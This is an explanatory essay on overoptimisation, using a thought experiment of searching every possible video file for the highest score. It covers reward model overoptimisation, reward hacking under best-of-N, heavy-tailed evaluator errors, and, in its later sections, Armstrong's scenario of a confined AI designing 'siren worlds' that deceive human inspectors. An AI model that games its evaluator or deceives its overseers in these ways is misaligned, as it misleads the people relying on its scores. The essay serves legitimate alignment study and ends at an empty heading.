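# Searching all possible video files for the highest score: why the winner may be an exploit

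## The thought experiment and its terms

The search over all video files is a thought experiment about optimisation, which means looking for whatever makes some number as large as possible. A machine goes through every possible ten-megabyte file, scores each one, and returns the file with the highest score. The score stands for something people want from a video, such as a viewer's approval, a trained model's rating, or the number of minutes someone keeps watching. According to the argument built on this case, the machine is more likely to return a file that exploits whatever produces the score than the best short film that could exist. Such a file might hijack the scoring software, cause a scoring model to make a wildly wrong judgement, or manipulate or even injure the viewer.

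Nobody could build the machine, but the thought experiment is useful because it removes the problem of finding good files and leaves only the problem of expressing how good a file is as a number.

### Every file of ten megabytes

A computer file is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Ten megabytes is 80,000,000 bits, enough for about 80 seconds of video at one megabit per second. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible strings, so there are 2^80,000,000 files of this size. Including all shorter files would increase that count by less than half a percent. Written out, 2^80,000,000 has roughly 24 million digits (80,000,000 times the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is about 0.30103). The usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80 digits.

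The list is therefore finite and includes every video of that size that anyone has made or could make. For example, it includes the missing reel of a lost silent film, cut into 80-second pieces, and upside-down copies of those pieces.

Almost none of the files on the list are watchable. MP4 files normally have the letters "ftyp" in their fifth to eighth bytes. Those letters fix 32 bits, so only about one random file in 4.3 billion has them in place, and a player needs much more than that to show a picture. If the machine instead ignored formats and read the bits directly as pixel brightness, every file would play, but nearly all would show static, because random bits lack the similarity between neighbouring pixels that recognisable pictures tend to have.

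A tiny share of this space can still be a huge number of files. Suppose being watchable fixes 79 million of the 80 million bits. Only one file in 2^79,000,000 is then watchable, but that still leaves 2^1,000,000 watchable files, a number with about 301,000 digits. The same arithmetic applies to harmful files, or to any other kind.

Real systems choose from far fewer candidates. YouTube has billions of videos, and its recommender filters them down to a handful for each viewer, as a guest explains in an interview published by Sentinel, a forecasting group. Search strength in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates a search in effect chooses among, and it allows the two cases to be compared. Picking the best of eight billion videos is a search of about 33 bits. An exhaustive search, also called argmax, scores every candidate and returns the one with the highest score. Over all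 ten-megabyte files, its strength is 80 million bits.

### Score, intended value and error

Let U be the score and V the intended value, meaning what the people who set the score wanted from the video. The error E is the difference between them, so U = V + E. This equation is true by definition, but it requires V to be on the same scale as U. A cookery lesson that deserves 7 out of 10 and gets 7.5 has an error of 0.5, while a flickering pattern that deserves 0 and gets 9.8 has an error of 9.8.

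The evaluator is the program, learned model or person that produces the score. An exploit file scores high because of a flaw in the evaluator, not because it has the value the score is meant to measure. The flickering pattern is an exploit file. It is also what engineers would call a degenerate output, which is a high-scoring file with no worth as a video, such as noise, a frozen picture or a repeated pattern. Other exploit files could pass for ordinary videos, such as a handsome, well-edited film that persuades the viewer to give it full marks.

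The trouble is that nobody has V in a form that a machine could calculate. Anyone who did would use it as the score.

### Three things that "score" can mean

A score may be a fixed calculation on the file, such as average brightness or the amount of change between one frame and the next. The same file always gets the same score, and nobody has to watch it. A white screen wins on average brightness, and a video that flickers between black and white wins on change. Both are worthless as videos, and their effect on a viewer has no bearing on their rank. An actual computer has to do the calculation, though, and its software may have bugs. These make no difference if the score is defined as the formula's correct result, but if it is whatever number the computer prints, a file that corrupts the program's memory could set its own score.

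A score may also be a prediction of what an evaluator would say or do. According to the Sentinel interview, YouTube's recommender uses a trained model to predict how likely a viewer is to click on a video, how long they would watch and whether they would click through any advertisements. A reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict a score, does the same for ratings. Once training stops, such a network is also a fixed calculation, but its errors can come from two gaps, one between the network and the person it imitates and one between that person's verdict and the intended value. A file can win through the first gap alone if the network gives it a 10 even though any person would close it within a second. A video that really would hold someone spellbound for a day gets a high score only if the network, which has learned from ordinary videos, happens to predict that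 it would.

Lastly, the score may be a real event after the file is played, such as minutes watched or a purchase. Watching one candidate slightly changes the viewer, so a file's score has to be the number that would result if only that file were played to that viewer at that moment. Every effect of the file that changes this number counts, including effects that nobody foresaw. Minutes watched may be high because the viewer enjoys the video, keeps waiting for an ending that never comes, or is too ill to reach the off switch, or because the player has frozen with its clock still running. A fixed calculation includes none of these effects, and a prediction includes them only to the extent that the model has learned to predict them.

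"Minutes watched" is also ambiguous because it can mean the time people actually spend watching or the time recorded in the viewing log. A robot that collects stamps presents a similar distinction. In *The Stamp Collector*, Soares (2015) describes the robot as building a model of the world from its sensor data, predicting what each action would lead to, and taking the action with the most predicted stamps. It therefore chooses actions by their predicted outcomes in the world, which is Soares's response to the claim that it is really only maximising a stamp counter inside itself. Engineers could likewise describe two different video systems as maximising watch time. A system that chooses files by how long people will actually watch gains nothing from a file that corrupts the viewing log, while one that chooses by what the log will show gains a great deal from it.

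### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short:

1. The space of files contains exploit files.
2. At least one exploit file scores higher than every honest video, that is, every file whose score comes from its intended value.
3. The search returns the file with the highest score.
4. So the search returns an exploit file.

The last step has a small gap, because a video can be neither honest nor a plain exploit. For example, a magnificent film with an exploit in its final two seconds may outscore the same film without it. In terms of U = V + E, it has a large V and a large E. The premises guarantee that the winner is not an honest video, but they don't determine how much of its score is worth (V) and how much is error (E). That depends on how V and E are distributed across the files, especially on whether E has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common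 than under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a value more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, and one more than ten standard deviations above it about once in 10^23. With a heavy tail, doubling the threshold may make values above it only four times rarer.

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend because it requires only that the evaluator go badly wrong on at least one of the 2^80,000,000 files. For programs, the evidence is the record of security flaws in video-decoding software. For learned models, it is a large body of experiments with doctored inputs, including *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025), in which researchers altered videos so that a search model ranked them higher. For people, it includes the seizures that some viewers have when they see flashing images, and research on persuasion and compulsive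 viewing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because an evaluator can have flaws that are worth only a fraction of a point. The kind of score matters a good deal. If ratings stop at 10 and some honest videos reach 10, an exploit can at best tie, and the result depends on how the machine breaks ties. Minutes watched have no such ceiling. An honest 80-second film earns 80 seconds, or a few minutes if the viewer replays it, but a file that freezes the player with the clock running could earn a week. The most direct evidence on this premise comes from experiments on overoptimisation, which means pushing a score so far that the intended value falls while the score still rises. Researchers search harder and harder for outputs that a reward model scores highly, then check the results against a better judge.

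No existing machine satisfies premise 3. Engineers can instead use best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates from a generator and keeping the one with the highest score. With N at 1,024, this is a search of 10 bits. The candidates come from a base distribution, which is the probability that the generator produces each candidate before any selection by score. A generator trained on real videos gives nearly all the probability to files that resemble real videos. The relevant evidence is therefore how results change with the strength of the search and the source of the candidates. Someone who rejects the conclusion for practical purposes will usually reject premise 3, and can accept premises 1 and 2 in full.

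### Where the idea comes from

The version about video files has no established author. The most similar thought experiment is "The Stamp Collecting Device" by the computer scientist Nick Hay, quoted at length in the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. Hay's device has a model of the universe and is connected to the internet for a year. For every sequence of data packets it could send, it works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected, then sends the sequence with the largest count. That sequence, a string of bits like a video file, infects the internet. The design has no step at which the device could notice that its owner didn't want this. Hay anticipates the objection that such a clever machine would notice, and writes that it "simply selects the output maximizing the number of stamps."

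Stuart Armstrong made a similar point in 2014 about searching all possible future worlds, where the winners would be worlds fitted to pass inspection. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker did so in 2022 about machines that search all plans.

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a minimal version of the idealised maximiser, a magic box called Opt. It takes any program that assigns numbers to strings of n bits and returns the string with the highest number. Brute force would need 2^n evaluations of the program, but Opt takes only as long as n evaluations. For a ten-megabyte file, n is 80 million. If each evaluation played an 80-second video in full, Opt would need about 200 years of playing time, or one day on some 74,000 machines. This speed is an assumption, and a commenter pointed out under the post that no known method avoids the 2^n evaluations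 in the worst case.

Two calls to Opt are enough to build a dangerous machine. The builder collects data from many sensors, one of which carries a reward signal, and uses Opt to find a program that predicts the data well. The builder then uses Opt again to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with the predictor. Christiano expects that such a system, run over a long period with a reward signal that is hard to tamper with, may try to gain influence in the world to get its reward. He asks whether Opt could also be used to build a system that is just as capable but stays responsive to its owners' instructions, and he leaves the question open. He thinks a proof that this is impossible would also be worth having.

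A commenter under the post noted that, given a way to test whether a policy behaves badly on a single input, Opt can search all inputs for one where it does. The owners of a video evaluator could use the same method to look for exploit files before relying on its scores. However, they would need a test that distinguishes an exploit from a good video, and such a test already contains much of V. Another commenter noted that Opt cannot search for a policy with a good worst case, because checking each candidate's worst case would mean running Opt inside the function it is maximising. So a single call to Opt can search for a flaw in a given evaluator, but not for an evaluator without flaws.

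Generated video has brought the idea closer to practice. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the connection in a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* and dated 2 June 2025 by Blockchain.News' *Veo 3 AI Video Generation* (2025). Until then, Karpathy wrote, platforms had ranked a finite stock of videos that people made at some expense. Creators learned what viewers liked, and ranking programs matched videos to viewers. He considered this a very poor optimiser, though good enough to get people addicted to TikTok. Veo 3, Google's video generator, produces its output with a neural network, so engineers can tune that output by gradient descent, a method that adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to improve a chosen measure. Karpathy's examples of such a measure were engagement, pupil dilation and clicks on advertisements.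 Repeatedly rewriting the prompts, without changing the network, might already be a strong enough search. Karpathy doubted that people would like what "optimal" looks like.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, goes further and predicts that young people will watch for twelve hours a day instead of the current two or three. Neither forecast is based on a measurement. The part about gradient descent also has a technical problem, because the method needs an unbroken chain of calculation from the pixels to the score. A reward model or a predictor of watch time can provide that chain, but a human viewer can't. A platform that followed Karpathy's recipe would therefore be maximising a network's prediction, with all its errors, and would find out how its videos affect real people only by showing them the videos.

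## Why the highest score tends to contain the largest error

An evaluator can be right on average about every file and still overrate the file that wins. Suppose three short films all deserve a 5, and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over many repetitions, each film's score averages 5, but the highest of the three scores averages about 5.85. With ten films, it averages about 6.54. The search returns the film with the largest positive error, so the winner outscores the others without being any better.

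This happens even when the films aren't equally good. In U = V + E, the error E averages 0 for each file, so the best film's score U averages its intended value V. The winning score is never lower than the best film's score, so it averages at least that value. The winner's own value can't be higher than the best film's. The winner's score is therefore, on average, at least as high as its value, and the two averages are equal only if the best film always wins. Otherwise, the winner's error averages more than 0.

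James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, writing for decision analysts. An analyst who estimates the payoffs of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect it to return less than estimated. The winner's curse in auctions is similar. The highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value, and so overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N, where every extra candidate is another chance for the reward model to score a candidate too highly.

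### How bell curves divide the winning score

The size of the disappointment depends on how much the candidates differ in value and how much the evaluator errs. Suppose V follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and E follows one with an average of 0 and a spread of s. Suppose also that the two are independent, meaning that a file's value gives no information about its error. Scores then follow a bell curve with a spread of √(1 + s²), and among files with a score of u the average intended value is

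u / (1 + s²).

This is a special case of a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves in an appendix. In general, V's share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), where Var is the variance, or the spread squared.

The highest of a million draws from a bell curve lies about 4.86 spreads above the average. If errors vary as much as value does (s = 1), scores have a spread of 1.41 and the winner scores about 6.9. Half of that, about 3.4, is value. If errors vary three times as much as value (s = 3), the winner scores about 15.4, but only a tenth of that, about 1.5, is value, and the other 13.8 is error.

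The winner usually isn't the file with the largest error, but the more errors vary relative to value, the closer the winner's error comes to the largest. With s = 1, the largest error among the million files is about 4.9 and the winner's is only 3.4. With s = 3, the largest is 14.6 and the winner's is 13.8.

Even so, the winner with a V of 1.5 is better than about 94% of the candidates, and a longer search would find a slightly better one. Ordinary error of this sort makes the winner worse than its score indicates, but it doesn't make it an exploit file, so the strong claim about video files needs further support.

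This error is also fairly easy to correct for. The essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by V's share. If the share is the same for every file, the correction lowers the owners' expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the winner when the evaluator is less reliable on some files than on others. Suppose one file scores 9 where errors have a spread of 3, and another scores 5 where they have a spread of 1. The corrected scores are 0.9 and 2.5, so the file with the lower original score is the better choice. This correction requires knowing how reliable the evaluator is on each kind of file.

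Bell curves give absurd answers for the full list of ten-megabyte files. The highest of 2^80,000,000 draws would lie about 10,500 spreads above the average, and with s = 1 the winner's V would be about 7,400, but no 80-second film is that good. If value has a ceiling and errors still follow a bell curve, the winner's V ends up close to the ceiling, because a slightly better film needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, and at that extreme a slightly smaller error is much more probable. Nearly all of the winner's score is then error, yet the file is nearly the best film possible, so a huge error doesn't by itself show that a file is worthless.

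### When extreme errors are common

When errors have a heavy tail, the highest scores come mostly from error. Suppose first that V and E both follow bell curves with a spread of 1. A file that scores 20 is then about e^100 times as likely to have a value of 10 and an error of 10 as a value of 0 and an error of 20, so extreme scores come from files with both an unusually high value and an unusually large error. Now suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x². An error above 20 is a quarter as likely as an error above 10, while only about one file in 10^23 has a value of 10. Nearly every file that scores 20 will therefore have an ordinary value and a huge error.

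The table shows the winner's average V for three kinds of error. In each case, V follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 and is independent of E. The heavy-tailed error is never below 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Candidates | Bell-curve error, spread 1 | Bell-curve error, spread 3 | Heavy-tailed error, chance 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
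| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a small search improves the result, but the improvement disappears as the search grows. The highest-scoring of a million files typically scores around 1,200 but is no more valuable than a file picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Their theorem uses a slightly stricter condition, under which a huge sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. If V and E are independent, V has a finite average, and V's tail is sufficiently thinner than E's, then the average V of files scoring above a threshold approaches the average V of all files as the threshold rises. Under the companion theorem,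 if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as in a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then the average V of high-scoring files grows without limit as the threshold rises.

A score over a finite list of files cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because some file has the largest error and the tail stops there. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve describes them well. The theorem is then a good guide to what happens as a search moves out along the tail, but the result at the very end depends on the few files there.

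Engineers who train a generator against a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from the base distribution. Heavy-tailed errors defeat this penalty. With the error in the table's last column, for example, a generator could leave 9,999 outputs in 10,000 unchanged and replace the remaining one with a file whose error is above a million. Its average score would rise by about 200, but the average value of its outputs would barely change. The KL divergence would be only about 0.002 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two candidates. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that such generators exist for any heavy-tailed score, however small the allowed divergence. They don't claim that training will always lead to one, since that depends on how the training runs.

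Best-of-N can't do this, because it has to wait for the base generator to produce an extreme file by chance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits how fast the best-of-N score can rise. The limit applies to scores whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale and a smaller θ means a thicker tail. A bell curve has θ = 2, and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed. The average winning score then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, doubling the strength of the search in bits roughly quadruples this limit. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe case, in which the score has no limit even at a tiny distance from the base distribution.

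This is less reassuring than it may seem. The 1/x² tail is too heavy for the bound to apply, and with such errors the typical winning score grows as the square root of N. More importantly, the bound limits only the score, not the loss of value. Errors with θ = 1/2 are still heavy-tailed in the sense of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so if V follows a bell curve and is independent of them, the winner's V still returns to average, though the score climbs more slowly.

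Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, makes heavy-tailed errors. They used it to score 16,000 short passages written by a language model, Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for strings of text that Starling scored highly. The best one was only about 1.9 points above the usual score for Llama's text, and Llama would produce it by chance about once in 2^1,933 attempts. Results on 30,000 random strings were more ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

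These tests are evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation, at least for the reward models tested. But light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that their search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible strings. The list of possible ten-megabyte files is far longer.

### Errors that follow the kind of file

So far the errors have been random and unrelated to what is in the file, but real evaluators make systematic errors. For example, an early web search engine might serve users who want good omelet recipes by ranking pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". This would work quite well on the web as it stood, because pages about other topics seldom mentioned omelets, and the few that did, such as pages quoting "you can't make an omelet without breaking eggs", would do little harm. But among all possible ten-megabyte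 pages, the highest-scoring one is just the word "omelet" repeated about 1.4 million times, with no recipe.

That result isn't due to luck. A recipe page and a page of pure repetition get their scores for different reasons, and the search engine worked only because nobody yet had a reason to write repetitive pages. Once search engines could bring customers, advertisers began to fill their sales pages with popular search words. They were looking for high scores among pages that didn't exist yet, as the exhaustive search does on a larger scale with every possible video file.

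The general principle is Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular version, due to Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* explains several of them with short examples:

- Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect that bell curves produce. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones.
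- Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which score and value went together. The page with 1.4 million omelets is an example.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when score and value go together without one producing the other, so that, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts the definition, an intervention on one may not affect the other. Good cookery videos may tend to be well lit, but brightening a bad one doesn't improve the recipe.
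- Adversarial Goodhart needs somebody who games the measure on purpose, like the advertisers.

Extremal Goodhart matters most in the search over all video files because nearly every file on the list lies far outside what the evaluator's designers had in mind. The list also includes every file an adversary could make, so the search finds those files even though no adversary is involved.

In all such cases V and E are no longer independent, which can make the search result much better or much worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest harmless case, in which the evaluator adds the same constant to every file's score. Every score is wrong, possibly by a lot, but the ranking is still perfect and the search returns the best file. The same is true of an evaluator that reports 2V + 3. Its error is V + 3, so the file with the highest score has the largest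 error and is also the best film. Errors affect which file wins only if they change the order of the files near the top.

The reassuring result about bell curves can also fail when the errors depend on V. Kwa and colleagues imagine an evaluator that is exactly right about very good and very bad files but makes errors with a spread of 2 on mediocre files, those with V between −1 and 1. The errors average 0 at every level of value and have thin tails. Even so, the highest scores go to mediocre files, because an error of 9 on a mediocre file is much more likely than a value of 10. Kwa and colleagues give the winner's V in the limit as 0, the average. It should be 1, since files at the upper edge of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to win. With either limit, more searching eventually stops raising V.

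With bell curves it is possible to say exactly how much dependence does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and E vary together, with covariance c, which is negative if worse files tend to get more flattering errors. For very high scores, V's share of the score becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c).

They consider only cases where value varies more than error, and there the share is always positive. In other cases it can be negative. Suppose V has a spread of 1, E has a spread of 3, and c is −2, which is a correlation of about −0.67. Then the share is −1/6. The highest-scoring of a million candidates has a score of about 11.9 and a V of about −2, so it is worse than about 98% of the candidates. This can happen without a heavy tail if the evaluator's errors are large and tend strongly enough to raise the scores of bad files.

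The result is worse still when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which value has an average of 1 and can't go below 0, and the lower a file's value, the larger its error tends to be. If the chance of an error above x again falls as 1/x², files scoring above 10 have an average value of about 0.14, and those scoring above 20 only about 0.003. As the threshold rises, the average goes to 0, the worst possible value, whereas in the independent case the winner was merely no better than a random file.

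We have to test an evaluator to find out which of these cases applies to it. But the strong claim mathematically requires errors that are either heavy-tailed or larger for worse files. Examples of the second kind, such as the omelet page, are easier to find. The next section is about how often such files would have to occur to win.

### Value that rises and then falls

In experiments, V usually rises for a while as the search gets stronger and then declines. Khalaf and colleagues work out when this should happen with best-of-N. They rank all the generator's possible outputs by score and treat V as a function of the percentile. The winner of a best-of-N draw has an average percentile of N/(N + 1), so raising N moves the choice towards the top of the ranking. If V improves with the score at the bottom of the ranking but worsens near the top, a stronger search first raises V and then lowers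 it. If V improves at both ends, more search always helps, and if it worsens at both ends, any search does harm. V can even fall first and recover later, which they call reward grokking.

They state that V can turn only once as candidates are added, for any V with an upper and a lower limit, which is too general. Suppose V is high only between the 85th and 95th percentiles and again between the 99.85th and 99.95th. The chance that the winner is a good file is then about 41% with ten candidates, 10% with a hundred and 38% with a thousand. The result holds if V itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. If V starts to worsen low enough in the ranking, the decline begins with the second candidate and there is no initial rise.

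A small region of bad scores is enough to mislead a search. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score agree with V except among the top few per cent, where a higher score meant a lower V. With 5% of the ranking reversed, a best-of-50 search picks a response from the reversed part about 92% of the time. They found that with about 50 or more candidates, a suitably softened selection gave about 10% more value than taking the top scorer. Finding the right amount of softening requires some measurements of V, which are usually scarce.

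A 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues made the pattern well known. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of texts, and then searched for texts that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's score served as V and the small model's as U.

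As the search got stronger, U kept rising while V rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N the curve fitted the formula

V = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. V peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, a search of about 16 bits, where it still held. For reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's parameters step by step to earn higher scores, they found a similar formula with βd replaced by β log d.

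Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more search was possible before V began to fall. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator started with a higher V and gained less from search, but its V peaked at about the same distance.

Gao and colleagues explain α mostly by regressional Goodhart and β mostly by extremal Goodhart. Their explanation of β has a good argument behind it, because independent bell-curve errors can slow the rise in V but never reverse it, so the decline needs another cause. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model might learn from ordinary texts that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they reach a similar conclusion and suspect that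 error and value depend on each other. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and theirs didn't.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on how a machine searches. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. An output affects this training in proportion to how likely the generator is to produce it, so errors on very improbable outputs make almost no difference over a limited period of training. Undervaluing mediocre outputs that the generator produces often can even help, because training then doesn't get stuck on them and reaches better ones sooner. An exhaustive search has no such protection from errors on improbable files, because it treats every file equally, however unlikely it is.

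In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to a question the 2022 experiment had left without a clear answer: how much search can a given amount of training data support? Their answer is that the gain in V grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. When K is small, this agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. Once K passes log M, further search brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation, so the owners should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data.

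To test this, Aouad and colleagues replaced the human with a reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest V that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M accounted for 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than the square root of log M when the training labels were noisy. The experiment is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It did not test how steeply V falls after the peak.

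The formula's proof uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the model, an evaluator has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, however many other candidates the search covers. With 300,000 comparisons, this limits the average gain to about 5.2 spreads of V. The model assumes that the values of different responses are independent bell-curve draws, so information about one response doesn't carry over to another. Real reward models do generalise and may do better, but they would have to generalise a very long way. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 13 nats, while an exhaustive search of the ten-megabyte files has a strength of about 55 million nats.

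## Why exploits can win although they are rare

An exhaustive search for the highest score can return an exploit even if good videos far outnumber exploits. They may well do so, since an exploit file has to trigger a particular flaw in the evaluator, whereas a video can be good in many ways. But the search selects a file by its score, regardless of how many similar files there are. Suppose the list contains a trillion good videos scoring between 9 and 9.5 and one exploit file scoring 9.8. A machine that picked at random among the files scoring above 9 would almost certainly return a good video. A machine that picked the highest score would return the exploit, even if there were a trillion times as many good videos in the same range.

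### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong (2014) worked through this objection for a search over possible future worlds in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He starts with a confined, evil superintelligent AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about. The AI can do harm only through its designs, so it designs a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. Even with all their values, questions and checks included, the inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a whole universe, so there is plenty of room for suffering where they don't look.

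If human minds have crude weaknesses, the AI could fill the siren world with coloured flashes that exploit them. Armstrong can also imagine falling for a subtler siren world. At first it looks complicated and wrong, with a hint that there is more to it. The longer he looks, the better he seems to understand his own values, and every doubt he has comes to seem to him like new evidence that the AI has understood them too.

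He then argues that no AI is needed. If an AI could design a siren world, that world is already among the possible ones, so a search through all of them will find it.

Armstrong himself raises the objection that good worlds may well be more common than siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the suffering and everything that conceals it, while a good world has nothing to conceal. He answers that marketing worlds also rank near the top. These are worlds that do extremely well at impressing the inspectors, by any means. They contain no deliberately hidden evil, and anything bad in them is a side effect of the effort to impress. Good worlds may outnumber siren worlds and still lose to marketing worlds, because people who are really happy don't spend their days announcing it to possible observers.

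In the comments he turns this into a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after happy people it doesn't control. The other has puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and an outside observer can't tell that they are puppets. The second has the advantage on any scale the observer uses. A film-maker who cares only about the score has the same advantage, because he can copy everything an honest film-maker does and add tricks. The highest score among all files therefore can't be lower than the highest among honest videos. It is higher only if some trick adds to the score, which is the argument's second premise.

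Extra checks don't remove the problem. If the owners filter worlds with a summary, then an automated test and finally a short human inspection, the three checks together form a more complicated evaluator, and the search will favour worlds that pass all three.

### One exploit is enough

Several commenters thought the argument still depended on proportions. One pointed out that some share of the worlds passing any test will be good, and that Armstrong had given no reason for this share to be smaller in one search than in another. Armstrong replied that what mattered was whether the search included even one siren or marketing world. In his example, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, so acceptable worlds are 10^20 times as common.

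A search of 10^102 random worlds would then find about 100 acceptable ones, and its chance of finding a siren or marketing world would be about 10^−18. With the same proportions, a search of 10^121 worlds would find about 10^21 acceptable ones and about ten siren or marketing worlds. Its chance of finding at least one siren or marketing world would be above 99.99%, and if it found any, one of them would take first place.

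The commenter answered that the first suitable world the search found would still be a siren only as often as sirens occur among suitable worlds. That is correct for a machine that stops at the first suitable world, but Armstrong's machine looks at every world it has drawn and picks the one with the highest score. A search of 10^121 candidates has a strength of about 402 bits. The exhaustive search of ten-megabyte files has a strength of 80 million bits, and it would include an exploit even if only one file were an exploit.

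Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for best-of-N. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top fraction δ of its ranking. With N candidates, the chance that the winner comes from the unreliable part is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. If δ is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% with a thousand candidates and 63% with a million. The flaw rarely affects the result when N is far below 1/δ, but once N reaches 1/δ, most winners come from the unreliable part. Good results in small searches are therefore weak evidence about larger ones. Engineers who tested this reward model on 10,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of missing the flaw.

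Another commenter argued that siren worlds might be less common than worlds run by an AI that simply shares people's values, because a siren world might take longer to describe. It has to be built around a detailed understanding of those values and also use that understanding to seduce people. Armstrong agreed that siren worlds are rare but replied that their complexity was irrelevant, since only their high scores make them a threat. He is right if the score has no ceiling, but complexity matters when many files tie, as shown below.

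### Why the winner might be worthless

None of this shows that the winner is bad. One commenter agreed that the highest-scoring world is unlikely to be the best, but saw no reason for it to be worse than a random acceptable world. If score and value were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the winner would be as good as a random one on average. Since people design scores to follow value, the winner should be better.

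Armstrong replied that the things people want compete for resources, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. A second commenter found this implausible because many good things occur together. Engineers who ask for a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics. The same commenter expected a society with few abortions to also have little poverty and few unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that even if a world can have a lot of two good things, the world with the most of one may not have much of the other. For example, the world with the fewest abortions has no pregnancies, and possibly no people.

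The commenters are right that different peaks don't by themselves make the winner worse than average. In the bell-curve cases of the previous section, the winner was better than average as long as errors were independent of value. Competition for resources is also a weak reason to expect a worthless video, because an exploit that takes up ten kilobytes leaves 99.9% of a ten-megabyte file free, enough for a good film.

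A better reason is that an exploit may get the same score whatever the rest of the file contains. A copy with a good film attached would then score no higher than a copy with random bits attached. Nearly all ways of filling the free space are worthless, so the search is likely to return a file with a good film only if the film adds to the score.

### When bad files have the wider spread

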